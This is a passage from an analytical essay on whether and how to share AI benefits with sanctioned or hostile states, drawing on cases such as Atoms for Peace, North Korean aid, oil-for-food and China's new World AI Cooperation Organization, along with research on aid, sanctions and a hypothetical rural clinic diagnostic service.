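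Benefit-sharing proposals would raise living standards in the rival country without changing the balance of power much. A government that had to give up its own advanced AI would probably want some power in return, such as a vote on how the leading country uses its systems, or technology it could keep.

Sharing security information with a rival has a small precedent. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions. Debris from a collision would endanger American satellites too. Collision warnings are also of little use for anything else, but few AI benefits are as easy to confine to one purpose.

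### China's AI cooperation organisation

In June 2026, while the G7 was discussing access for trusted partners, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a global AI cooperation organisation, according to Stan's *China pitches free AI for the developing world as the G7 debates* (2026). On 16 July, 29 countries, including Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, signed a treaty to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Iran and Sudan signed on 31 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). At least four of the five countries under broad sanctions have now signed.

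WAICO is not fully running yet. The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the treaty on 6 November. Three days later, the state news agency Xinhua reported that China was the first country to ratify it and that there were 38 founding members. A foreign ministry spokesman said China would keep working to bring the organisation into operation.

The organisation's stated purpose resembles OpenAI's promise. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes it as AI development "for the benefit of all humanity" in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). The RCC, a regional communications body whose members include Russia and Belarus, lists wider access to AI technologies and services among the organisation's objectives in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

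Xinhua reported in July that WAICO's first priority will be to help countries build AI skills through training, technical cooperation and joint research. It will also match countries that have technology with countries that want it. Xinhua gives no amounts of money, chips or computing time, but says membership will not put "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development or stop it from working with others. Amodei and O'Keefe would require countries to accept conditions before they share in the benefits, whereas China is advertising a lack of conditions.

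Sanctioned governments will also have a say in how WAICO works. Its council needs two thirds of the members for a quorum, and it decides by consensus if it can, or otherwise by two thirds of those present and voting (Magliveras, 2026). If all 38 founders ratify, 26 members would make a quorum, and 18 votes would be enough to pass a decision at a meeting of that size. Many governments have had no comparable role elsewhere. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN study that found 118 countries took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

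The lack of conditions can harm people under repressive governments. According to a commentary from Ludovika, a Hungarian university, statements about WAICO hardly mention human rights. A police ministry could presumably send its engineers to the training courses. For now the effect, good or bad, is probably small, since Iranians can already use DeepSeek's free models. CEIAS, a Central European think tank, calls China's bid to lead AI governance "more aspirational than impactful", but advises Europe not to dismiss it.

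### People who did not choose their rulers

The moral argument for including people in sanctioned countries has four steps:

1. Nobody should lose an important benefit because of the conduct of rulers they did not choose and cannot remove.
2. Most people in Iran, North Korea and China did not choose their rulers in free elections and cannot vote them out.
3. A plan that excludes a whole country because of its government makes these people lose the benefit for that reason.
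4. Therefore, a plan should not exclude them on those grounds.

A provider might reject the third step by saying that it wants to prevent harm, not to punish anyone. This leads to the strongest objection, which is that if AI helps a regime track down its opponents or attack a neighbouring country, the victims did not choose its rulers either. People in Kharkiv have no vote in Russia and are innocent too, so the innocence of Russian patients cannot justify sharing every benefit.

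The argument still limits what a provider can reasonably refuse. It is strong for a finished medicine, which gives the rulers little, and weak for a large shipment of chips. In cases between these, a provider that refuses should have to show that the particular benefit would do serious harm. This burden is heavier for a company that has promised to benefit everyone.

### Whether sharing makes a rival less likely to race

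Sharing could also be in the leading country's own interest:

1. A state takes risks to develop AI first partly because it fears what will happen if a rival wins.
2. A believable promise of a share in the winner's gains makes losing less costly.
3. A state with less to fear from losing has less reason to rush, or to attack the leader's data centres.
4. Therefore, the leader can make itself safer by promising to share.

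Dennis and colleagues make this argument about races, but warn that some kinds of sharing could have the opposite effect. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose winning is worth 100 to a state that is behind, losing is worth 0, and joining the race reduces its payoff by 15 either way. With a 30 percent chance of winning, racing is worth 30 − 15 = 15 on average, so the state races. The table shows how large a share the leader would have to promise to keep the state out.

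| Who gets the share | If the rival has a 30% chance of winning | If it has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| The rival, whenever it does not win | More than 50 | More than 70 |
| The rival, only if it stays out of the race | More than 15 | More than 35 |

In the first row, a rival that races and loses still collects its share, *s*. With a 30 percent chance of winning, it can therefore expect to gain only 0.3 × (100 − *s*) by racing, which is less than the cost of 15 when *s* is above 50. In the second row, the rival gives up its share by racing, so a much smaller promised share is enough to deter it. But the leader then has to find out whether the rival is racing in secret.

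The last column shows that if the leader hands over technology that raises the rival's chance from 30 to 50 percent, it has to promise a larger share to get the same restraint. Dennis and colleagues cite Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) on the same danger. Money and medicine are safer in this respect than chips or engineering knowledge, although a government can use money to buy chips.

The hardest problem is getting the rival to believe the promise. A country that won a race to vastly superior AI might be too powerful for anyone to make it keep its word. In the example, a rival promised 60 for staying out would do so only if it thought it had more than a 25 percent chance of being paid. Even that much trust may be hard to win. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for sanctions relief, and the United States left the deal in 2018.

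The leader could win more trust by handing over part of the share in advance, in a form that it cannot take back. But the AI benefits that are hardest to take back, chips and model parameters, would also help the rival most in a race. The argument therefore holds for benefits that add little to a rival's power, but these may be too small to keep a government that fears for its survival from racing.

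### Withholding benefits as leverage

The case for withholding also has four steps:

1. A hostile government wants a benefit that it cannot get in a similar form elsewhere.
2. It would change its conduct to obtain the benefit.
3. It would have no reason to change if it received the benefit anyway.
4. Therefore, the provider should withhold the benefit until the government changes.

This has sometimes worked. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions the next year. But in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons.

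The first step is doubtful for AI because a government can download Chinese models instead. American chips are harder to replace, but when the US government allowed H200 sales to China, the Chinese government restricted the imports.

A more basic objection is that the people who lose the benefit cannot change the policy. A ruler who cares little about rural clinics will not make concessions to get them a better diagnostic tool, and a ruler who already has access through a reseller loses nothing by refusing. Leverage should therefore work best with things rulers want for themselves, such as advanced chips. Leverage is a poor reason to withhold a medical or educational service, unless the government depends on that service to stay in power.

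Using benefits as leverage is also incompatible with promising them unconditionally to everyone. If a company says that AI will benefit all of humanity but supports withholding it from Iranians until their government changes its policies, its promise to Iranians depends on what that government does.

### When an offer becomes coercion

The recipient may see the provider's leverage as coercion. Dennis and colleagues are mainly worried about poorer countries, but their examples apply to hostile ones too. In one, a leading AI state restricts trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offers to ease the restriction in exchange for an agreement that mostly protects its own lead. In another, a country comes to rely on a foreign model for its public services, and the provider threatens to switch the model off unless the country adopts certain policies.

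The philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay *Coercion* suggests that a proposal is, roughly, an offer if it makes someone better off than they would otherwise expect to be, and a threat if it makes them worse off. A proposal to give Cuban hospitals a new AI service if Cuba accepts monitoring is an offer, because Cuba can refuse and be no worse off. A proposal to lift the trade restriction is a threat, because the provider created the problem it proposes to solve. The hospital service can also become a threat once the hospitals have dismissed their translators and cannot manage without it.

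The test is harder to apply to a country that has been under sanctions for decades. Cuba's government compares its position with what it would be under normal trade with the United States, while the US government compares it with the embargo in place since the 1960s, so the same proposal can seem coercive to Cuba and generous to the United States.

Safety rules can also be coercive. Dennis and colleagues cite the growing resentment caused by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states accepted restrictions that five powers did not. Shared chips with built-in monitoring could have a similar effect. But sharing powerful technology with a hostile state without any controls puts other people at risk, so some loss of independence for the recipient may be justified. The recipient should at least know from the start what would lead the provider to cut it off.

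*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) describes benefit sharing as another form of soft-power rivalry between the United States and China, in which poorer countries have to choose a supplier and may become dependent on it. The paper suggests that a country with a large market, such as India, could bargain for better terms. Iran and Cuba cannot choose between the two suppliers, because American companies will not serve them. This leaves them more dependent on China and gives China less reason to offer them good terms.

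### Whether the nuclear bargain carries over to AI

Amodei and O'Keefe both draw on nuclear policy. In a series of articles on Atoms for Peace, peace researcher Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University and a co-author argue that the program's bargain is hard to adapt to AI, partly because AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material. Inspectors can measure how far uranium is enriched, but they can't tell from a model's parameters whether it will translate for doctors or for the secret police.

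They also point out that it is very difficult to verify that an advanced AI system is safe. A safety test covers only some of what a model might do, and the model's owner can retrain it afterwards. Keeping an inventory of models doesn't help much either. Nuclear inspectors can notice that plutonium is missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place.

Chips are a partial answer because they are physical, scarce and countable. O'Keefe would control them much as nuclear policy controls highly enriched uranium. But counting a country's chips does not show how it uses them. Hatz and her co-author also fear that restricting chips could deepen divisions between states and provoke an arms race.

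The critics slightly overstate the contrast between nuclear technology and AI, because the nuclear treaty allows members to come close to having weapons-grade material. AI is harder to control mainly because it is so easy to copy, and because the same system can serve civilian and repressive uses without a separate stage of production.

The comparison can still be useful as a warning, since Hatz and her co-author note that Atoms for Peace sped up the spread of nuclear weapons in some cases. Anyone who cites the programme as a model for sharing AI should also explain how they would keep the shared technology from being used for weapons, as the CIRUS reactor was in India.

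Hatz and her co-author suggest basing the rules on dangerous capabilities instead of hardware. Under what they call "if-then commitments", developers could continue their work unless a test found a capability that everyone had agreed in advance was dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. This would give AI something closer to a weapons-grade threshold. But it works only for models that the testers can examine, and a hostile government could hide its most dangerous model, as Iran hid its plutonium experiments.

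## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the seven cases, including what the population and the regime each gained. North Korea's food and fuel have separate rows because outsiders checked them so differently.

| Case | What outsiders gave | Who distributed it | How outsiders checked | What the population gained | What the regime gained | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
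| Atoms for Peace | Reactors, fuel, training | Recipient governments | IAEA inspections, but none at CIRUS | Medical isotopes, crop research, some electricity | Plutonium for India's first bomb, practice for Iran | Soviet Union, later Khan's network |
| Vaccines and medical technology | Doses, virus strains, factory know-how | Health ministries | WHO visits, little checking of factories | The end of smallpox, far less polio | Savings and credit; for Iraq, help with weapons | Usually several |
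| North Korea: food | Grain | State ration system | Visits that officials chose | More food, though not always for those in greatest need | Foreign currency it did not spend on food | China, South Korea |
| North Korea: fuel and reactors | Heavy fuel oil, two unfinished reactors | Seven state plants | Meters on the boilers | Some heat and light | Fuel worth about $60 million a year | China, for some oil |
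| Oil-for-food | Supervised trade | Iraq's government, UN agencies in the north | UN account and contract reviews | Nearly twice as much food in the ration | $1.8 billion in illicit payments | Smugglers |
| Humanitarian exemptions | Permission to send aid and medicine | Charities, traders, ministries | Sanctions lists, audits | Food and medicine, with many gaps | Hard currency and fees | Few for specialised drugs |
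| Internet services for Iranians | Permission to offer software, smuggled satellite terminals | Foreign companies, smugglers | Account checks | Less censored communication for some | Reported military use of Starlink | Iranian services the state can monitor |
| Advanced AI | Hosted models, chips, open-weight models | Companies, or anyone with a copy | Logs for hosted models, almost nothing for open ones | Mostly free Chinese models | The same models, and resold access to others | Chinese developers |

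Eight cases can disprove a claim that something always works, but they cannot show how often it works. These cases are also famous, and people remember disasters and triumphs better than ordinary projects.

### Four explanations of success

The simplest explanation for why some benefits were shared more successfully than others, that they had little military use, fits smallpox vaccine well but North Korea's food aid poorly. Wheat is nearly as harmless as vaccine, yet the government cut its own food purchases as the aid arrived. Sharing a harmless product avoids supplying a weapon, but the recipient government can still save money by buying less of that product itself.

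Who hands out the goods may matter more. Aid trucks from Turkey reached people in northwest Syria whom Assad would probably have left hungry, and his central bank took no cut. But Iraq's government distributed the oil-for-food ration itself, and the food still reached almost everyone. A universal ration can therefore partly substitute for an independent distributor, at least where outsiders can check that officials follow the rules.

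Providers often rely on monitoring how recipients use a benefit and on being able to cut it off. The fuel oil sent to North Korea supports this approach, because the boilers had meters and perhaps 5 percent of the oil was diverted. But the polio vaccine project succeeded even though Sabin could not have taken his strains back from Soviet factories. Cutting off supply also leaves a provider with little further leverage. North Korea expelled the inspectors within weeks of the oil shipments ending in November 2002.

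The last explanation is that the regime has to want its people to have the benefit. COVID-19 vaccines fit this well. North Korea refused free doses and its people got none, while Iran vaccinated more than half its population within months of starting large-scale imports. Instagram counts against this explanation, since many Iranians used it for years although the state blocked it. But they could do so only while the state left some international connections open, and in 2026 it twice cut nearly all of them.

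The regime's attitude seems to determine how many people a benefit reaches, at least when delivery depends on the regime's ports, clinics or cables. That attitude is a poor predictor of what the regime gains, because rulers also welcome things they can exploit. None of the four explanations accounts for substitution, which depends on what the state was already paying for.

### Whether foreign aid prolongs autocratic rule

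Political scientists have compared many countries to find out whether outside help keeps autocrats in power. *The Political Roots of Poverty*, published in The National Interest, gives one of the highest estimates, that each dollar of aid per person raises an autocrat's chance of surviving another year in office by about 4 percent, after adjusting for economic growth, debt and other influences. The average autocracy received about $8 per person, which implies an increase of roughly 30 percent.

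The estimate makes sense only for rulers who were already in trouble, and the article applies the 30 percent to "poorly performing leaders". If a leader had a 50 percent chance of lasting the year, $8 of aid would raise it to about 66 percent. The same proportional increase would put a leader who started at 80 percent above 100.

*Does Foreign Aid Support Autocrats, Democrats, or Both?* (Kono and Montinola, 2009) found that years of continued aid help autocrats more than democrats, because an autocrat can save the money for a future crisis. Current aid helps democrats more, since they have less in reserve. A government cannot store access to a hosted AI model, although it can set aside any money that the access saves.

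*Aid Is Not Oil* (Bermeo 2016) argues that aid protects autocrats only in some circumstances. In data for 1973 to 2010, aid was associated with a lower chance of democratic change only during the Cold War, when donors often cared more about keeping allies than about how those allies governed. After the Cold War, the association disappeared on average, but autocracies of particular strategic importance could still use aid to resist change. Bermeo's summary for general readers, published by Brookings under the same title, also distinguishes between democratic and authoritarian donors. If that distinction also matters for AI, Chinese and American offers could have different political effects even with equally good models.

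Sarr, Swanson and Ravetti (2015) found that aid can weaken autocrats. Most forms of aid increased political instability in resource-rich autocracies, a group that would include Iran, Russia and Venezuela, but humanitarian aid did not. By contrast, *Foreign Aid and Autocratic Survival*, a review of research, concluded that aid tends to stabilise regimes of any kind.

These studies have conflicting results partly because they measure different outcomes. A leader can fall while the regime survives, and a country can become unstable without either falling. Donors' choice of recipients can also bias the results, as it can with nuclear aid. If donors give more to friendly dictators who already look secure, aid will appear to keep dictators in power. If they rush money to allies at risk of losing power, aid will appear to bring them down.

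The research therefore gives little support to a general rule that helping people under an autocrat keeps the autocrat in office. The donor's aims and the form of the aid both seem to matter. The research is an imperfect guide to AI in sanctioned states, because many of them receive little ordinary development aid and because the studies measure aid in dollars, which is of little use for judging what a government can do with a copied model.

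### Whether sanctions shorten it

One possible reason to withhold AI from hostile governments is that denying them its benefits might bring them down. *Dealing with tyranny* (2010) found that sanctions made personalist dictators, whose rule depends on personal loyalty, more likely to lose power, either through a coup or by regular means, but had little effect on leaders of single-party and military regimes. One explanation is that a personalist ruler needs foreign income to pay a circle of supporters, while a ruling party or army can raise taxes instead.

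Even this may overstate the effect, since some of those leaders were in difficulty before the sanctions. *Hazards or Hassles* (2015) accounted for these differences in risk, used better data on how leaders lose power, and concluded that sanctions "rarely destabilize their targets".

*The causal effect of economic sanctions on political stability* (Tan, 2025) analyzed 9,230 country-year observations from 1949 to 2022 and found that sanctions reduced stability. The effect was larger in democracies than in autocracies, which can suppress dissent. This is compatible with *Hazards or Hassles*, because sanctions may increase unrest without causing the ruler to leave.

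Sanctions might also persuade a government to change its conduct. *Aid Sanctions and Hybrid Regimes* (Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti, 2026) covers 309 sanctions episodes from 1990 to 2018 and records whether the target gave in to at least some of the demands. Hybrid regimes, which hold multiparty elections but violate civil rights and put few limits on the leader, were significantly more likely to give in than closed autocracies. This suggests that sanctions are less likely to influence North Korea, Cuba or China, where no opposition party can compete for power.

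Suspending aid worked at least as well on hybrid regimes as ordinary economic sanctions did. Wealth protected these regimes from economic sanctions but apparently not from the loss of aid. Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti had expected this, because smugglers can profit from evading a trade ban, while replacing a donor requires another willing government. Withdrawing an AI service is probably more like a trade ban, since replacements are easy to find and some are free. The data show only that a government made a concession during the sanctions, not how far the sanctions caused it.

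Several studies suggest that sanctions make autocratic rule harsher. Peksen and Drury (2010), in *Coercive or corrosive*, found that sanctions reduced democratic freedoms between 1972 and 2000, and that comprehensive sanctions did more damage than limited ones. In response, *The Underestimated Effect of Democratic Sanctions* separated sanctions that aim to promote democracy from other sanctions, using data on EU, UN and US sanctions against authoritarian regimes from 1990 to 2010. The researchers described their findings as "rather optimistic" in E-International Relations.

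A newer study, *Re-examining the effects of Western sanctions on democracy and human rights*, extends the period to 2021 and again reaches the pessimistic conclusion. It covers sanctions meant to improve democracy or human rights, and uses 60 of the 86 occasions on which they began. The author compared each newly sanctioned country with others that had the same record of sanctions over the previous four years but were not newly sanctioned at that point, giving more weight to countries with similar coups, disputed elections, protests, civil conflicts and voting at the UN.

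On a democracy scale from 0 to 1, the sanctioned countries did about 0.06 worse than the comparison group in the year the sanctions began and 0.08 worse the year after. The gap between Norway and the United Kingdom in 2022 was also roughly 0.06. Human rights worsened too, but the two groups had already begun to diverge before the sanctions, so that result is less reliable. The move to sanctions on named officials and particular industries does not seem to have helped, because the effects after 2005 were no better than before.

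Even after the weighting, sanctioned countries had slightly more coups and disputed elections than the comparison group. Since a coup damages democracy by itself, the study may exaggerate the harm from sanctions. But it gives no reason to expect sanctions to make a country freer.

None of this research measured what happens when foreigners withhold software. Withholding AI is likely to put even less pressure on a government than an oil embargo, which cuts its revenue, because losing chatbots would deprive it of very little. The best reason for withholding an AI system is that it would help the regime do harm.

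### Ranking AI benefits by type

The ranking below is a judgement based on the cases. It starts with the type likely to give rulers the least relative to what the population gains.

1. Medicines found with AI are the safest. Substitution is the most serious risk, because the state may cancel purchases it had planned, and donated vaccines are the closest precedent. It makes no difference to a pill whether a person or a model found the molecule. A factory for making the medicine is riskier, as Iraq showed when it converted a vaccine plant to weapons work.
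2. Narrow applications, such as software that recognises crop diseases in photographs, come next. Officials could reserve them for loyal districts, which is probably the greatest danger. The best precedent is North Korea's heavy fuel oil, a product that suits a power station but cannot run a tank. Narrow software can still be harmful, though. A program that does nothing but transcribe a minority language would be very useful for wiretapping.
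3. With hosted access, the main risk is diversion, for example if a police officer uses a hospital's password. GitHub's licence for Iran fits best, since it opened the service to ordinary users and excluded the government.
4. Open-weight models mainly add dual-use capability. They resemble the vaccine technology that Cuba sold to Iran, because the seller could neither take it back nor see everything the buyer did with it. They rank above cash only because similar Chinese models are already free. A model far ahead of those would belong at the bottom.
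5. Cash is most exposed to fees and false exchange rates. In Syria, UN agencies lost about half the money they changed into local currency. The amount sent at least puts a limit on what the regime can take.
6. Chips in large numbers are the riskiest, again because of dual-use capability. The CIRUS reactor is the nearest precedent, since it went on running long after Canada had ended its help. Export controls also stop many regimes from buying chips freely, so a shipment can be worth more to them than its price. A few chips for a hospital are a much smaller risk.

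### A diagnostic service for rural clinics

Suppose a provider gets permission to offer an AI service to 200 rural clinics in a sanctioned country. The service reads chest X-rays, drafts referral letters and translates for patients who speak a minority language. Each clinic makes 40 requests a day and has a limit of 60. At first the service uses a general-purpose model running on the provider's own servers.

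The provider can log every request, so it would notice if a clinic started sending hundreds of police files. Smaller-scale misuse would be harder to spot. If the security service obtained all 200 passwords and used only each clinic's 20 spare requests, it could have 4,000 passages of intercepted conversation translated every day. The provider could refuse any translation that did not look medical, but that could block parts of real consultations, because patients also talk to doctors about their families, their work and sometimes the police.

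Providers can easily shut down hosted access. If the wrong people are using one clinic's account, the provider can close it and leave the other 199 open. But a government can also make the provider close all of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the American order against Anthropic's models arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday, and *License to model* (HSF Kramer, 2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The order arrived just before 1 a.m. on Saturday in Tehran, so a clinic there that relied on such a model would have found it gone at the start of the working week.

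The clinics' own government can also cut them off. A shutdown as long as Iran's in 2026, which lasted 86 days, would leave 688,000 requests from the 200 clinics unanswered.

Suppose instead that the provider releases the model's parameters and each clinic runs a copy. The service keeps working through an internet shutdown or a dispute with the US government, but it is probably less accurate, because a rural clinic can afford to run only a small model. The provider also can't fix mistakes in the clinics' copies. If doctors discover that the model misses tuberculosis in young children, the provider can correct a hosted version for everyone that night, but a clinic with its own copy might keep using the faulty one for years.

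Neither version is clearly better for patients' privacy. With hosted access, X-rays leave the country, a foreign company or court may be able to see them, and the regime can accuse the doctor of passing data to an enemy. A local copy avoids these risks but keeps the records where the police can seize them. This could matter a great deal to someone with a pellet wound from a protest, since the X-ray is evidence that he was there. A foreign server that deletes each image after reading it may be much safer for him than a local copy.

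The two versions differ most in how the security services could reuse them. With an open-weight model, officers don't need passwords, have no daily limit and leave no logs for the provider to read. If the model is no better than the free ones they already have, they gain little. But the provider may have trained it on the minority language so that it could talk to patients. If no other model handles that language well, the release would give the wiretappers a tool they lacked for understanding the conversations they intercept.

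The provider could therefore split the service by releasing a small model that only reads X-rays, which would be of little use to the police, and keeping the translation on its own servers. In a shutdown, clinics would lose translation but could still diagnose patients. The regime would probably still claim credit and decide which clinics took part, and neither version would do much to prevent that. Substitution is a minor concern because these clinics had no radiologists whom the state could stop paying.

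### Where the precedents fail

The most important difference from the earlier cases is that people can put a general-purpose model to new uses after delivery. India had to build a reprocessing plant before it could use CIRUS to make a bomb, but a security service with a capable model may only need to write different instructions, connect the model to a database of phone records, or train it further on its own files.

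Outsiders therefore cannot settle how risky a model is on the day they hand it over. The concerns about Fable 5's safety restrictions reached the US government within days of its public release, according to HSF Kramer. With hosted access, the provider can reassess the risk whenever someone finds a new danger. The provider can also create a new danger by upgrading the model, because every clinic account it approved when the model could do less gains the new abilities.

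The precedents are also a poor guide to how long a refusal delays a state. When Canada stopped its nuclear help, India took years longer to finish a power reactor. A provider that withholds an AI model may delay the regime by only a few months, until the next free model is released.

New uses also account for much of such a model's value to the clinics. A nurse might find that it can explain a foreign drug label, or plan a week of vaccinations around the bus timetable. A contract that allowed only the uses listed at the start would rule out both.
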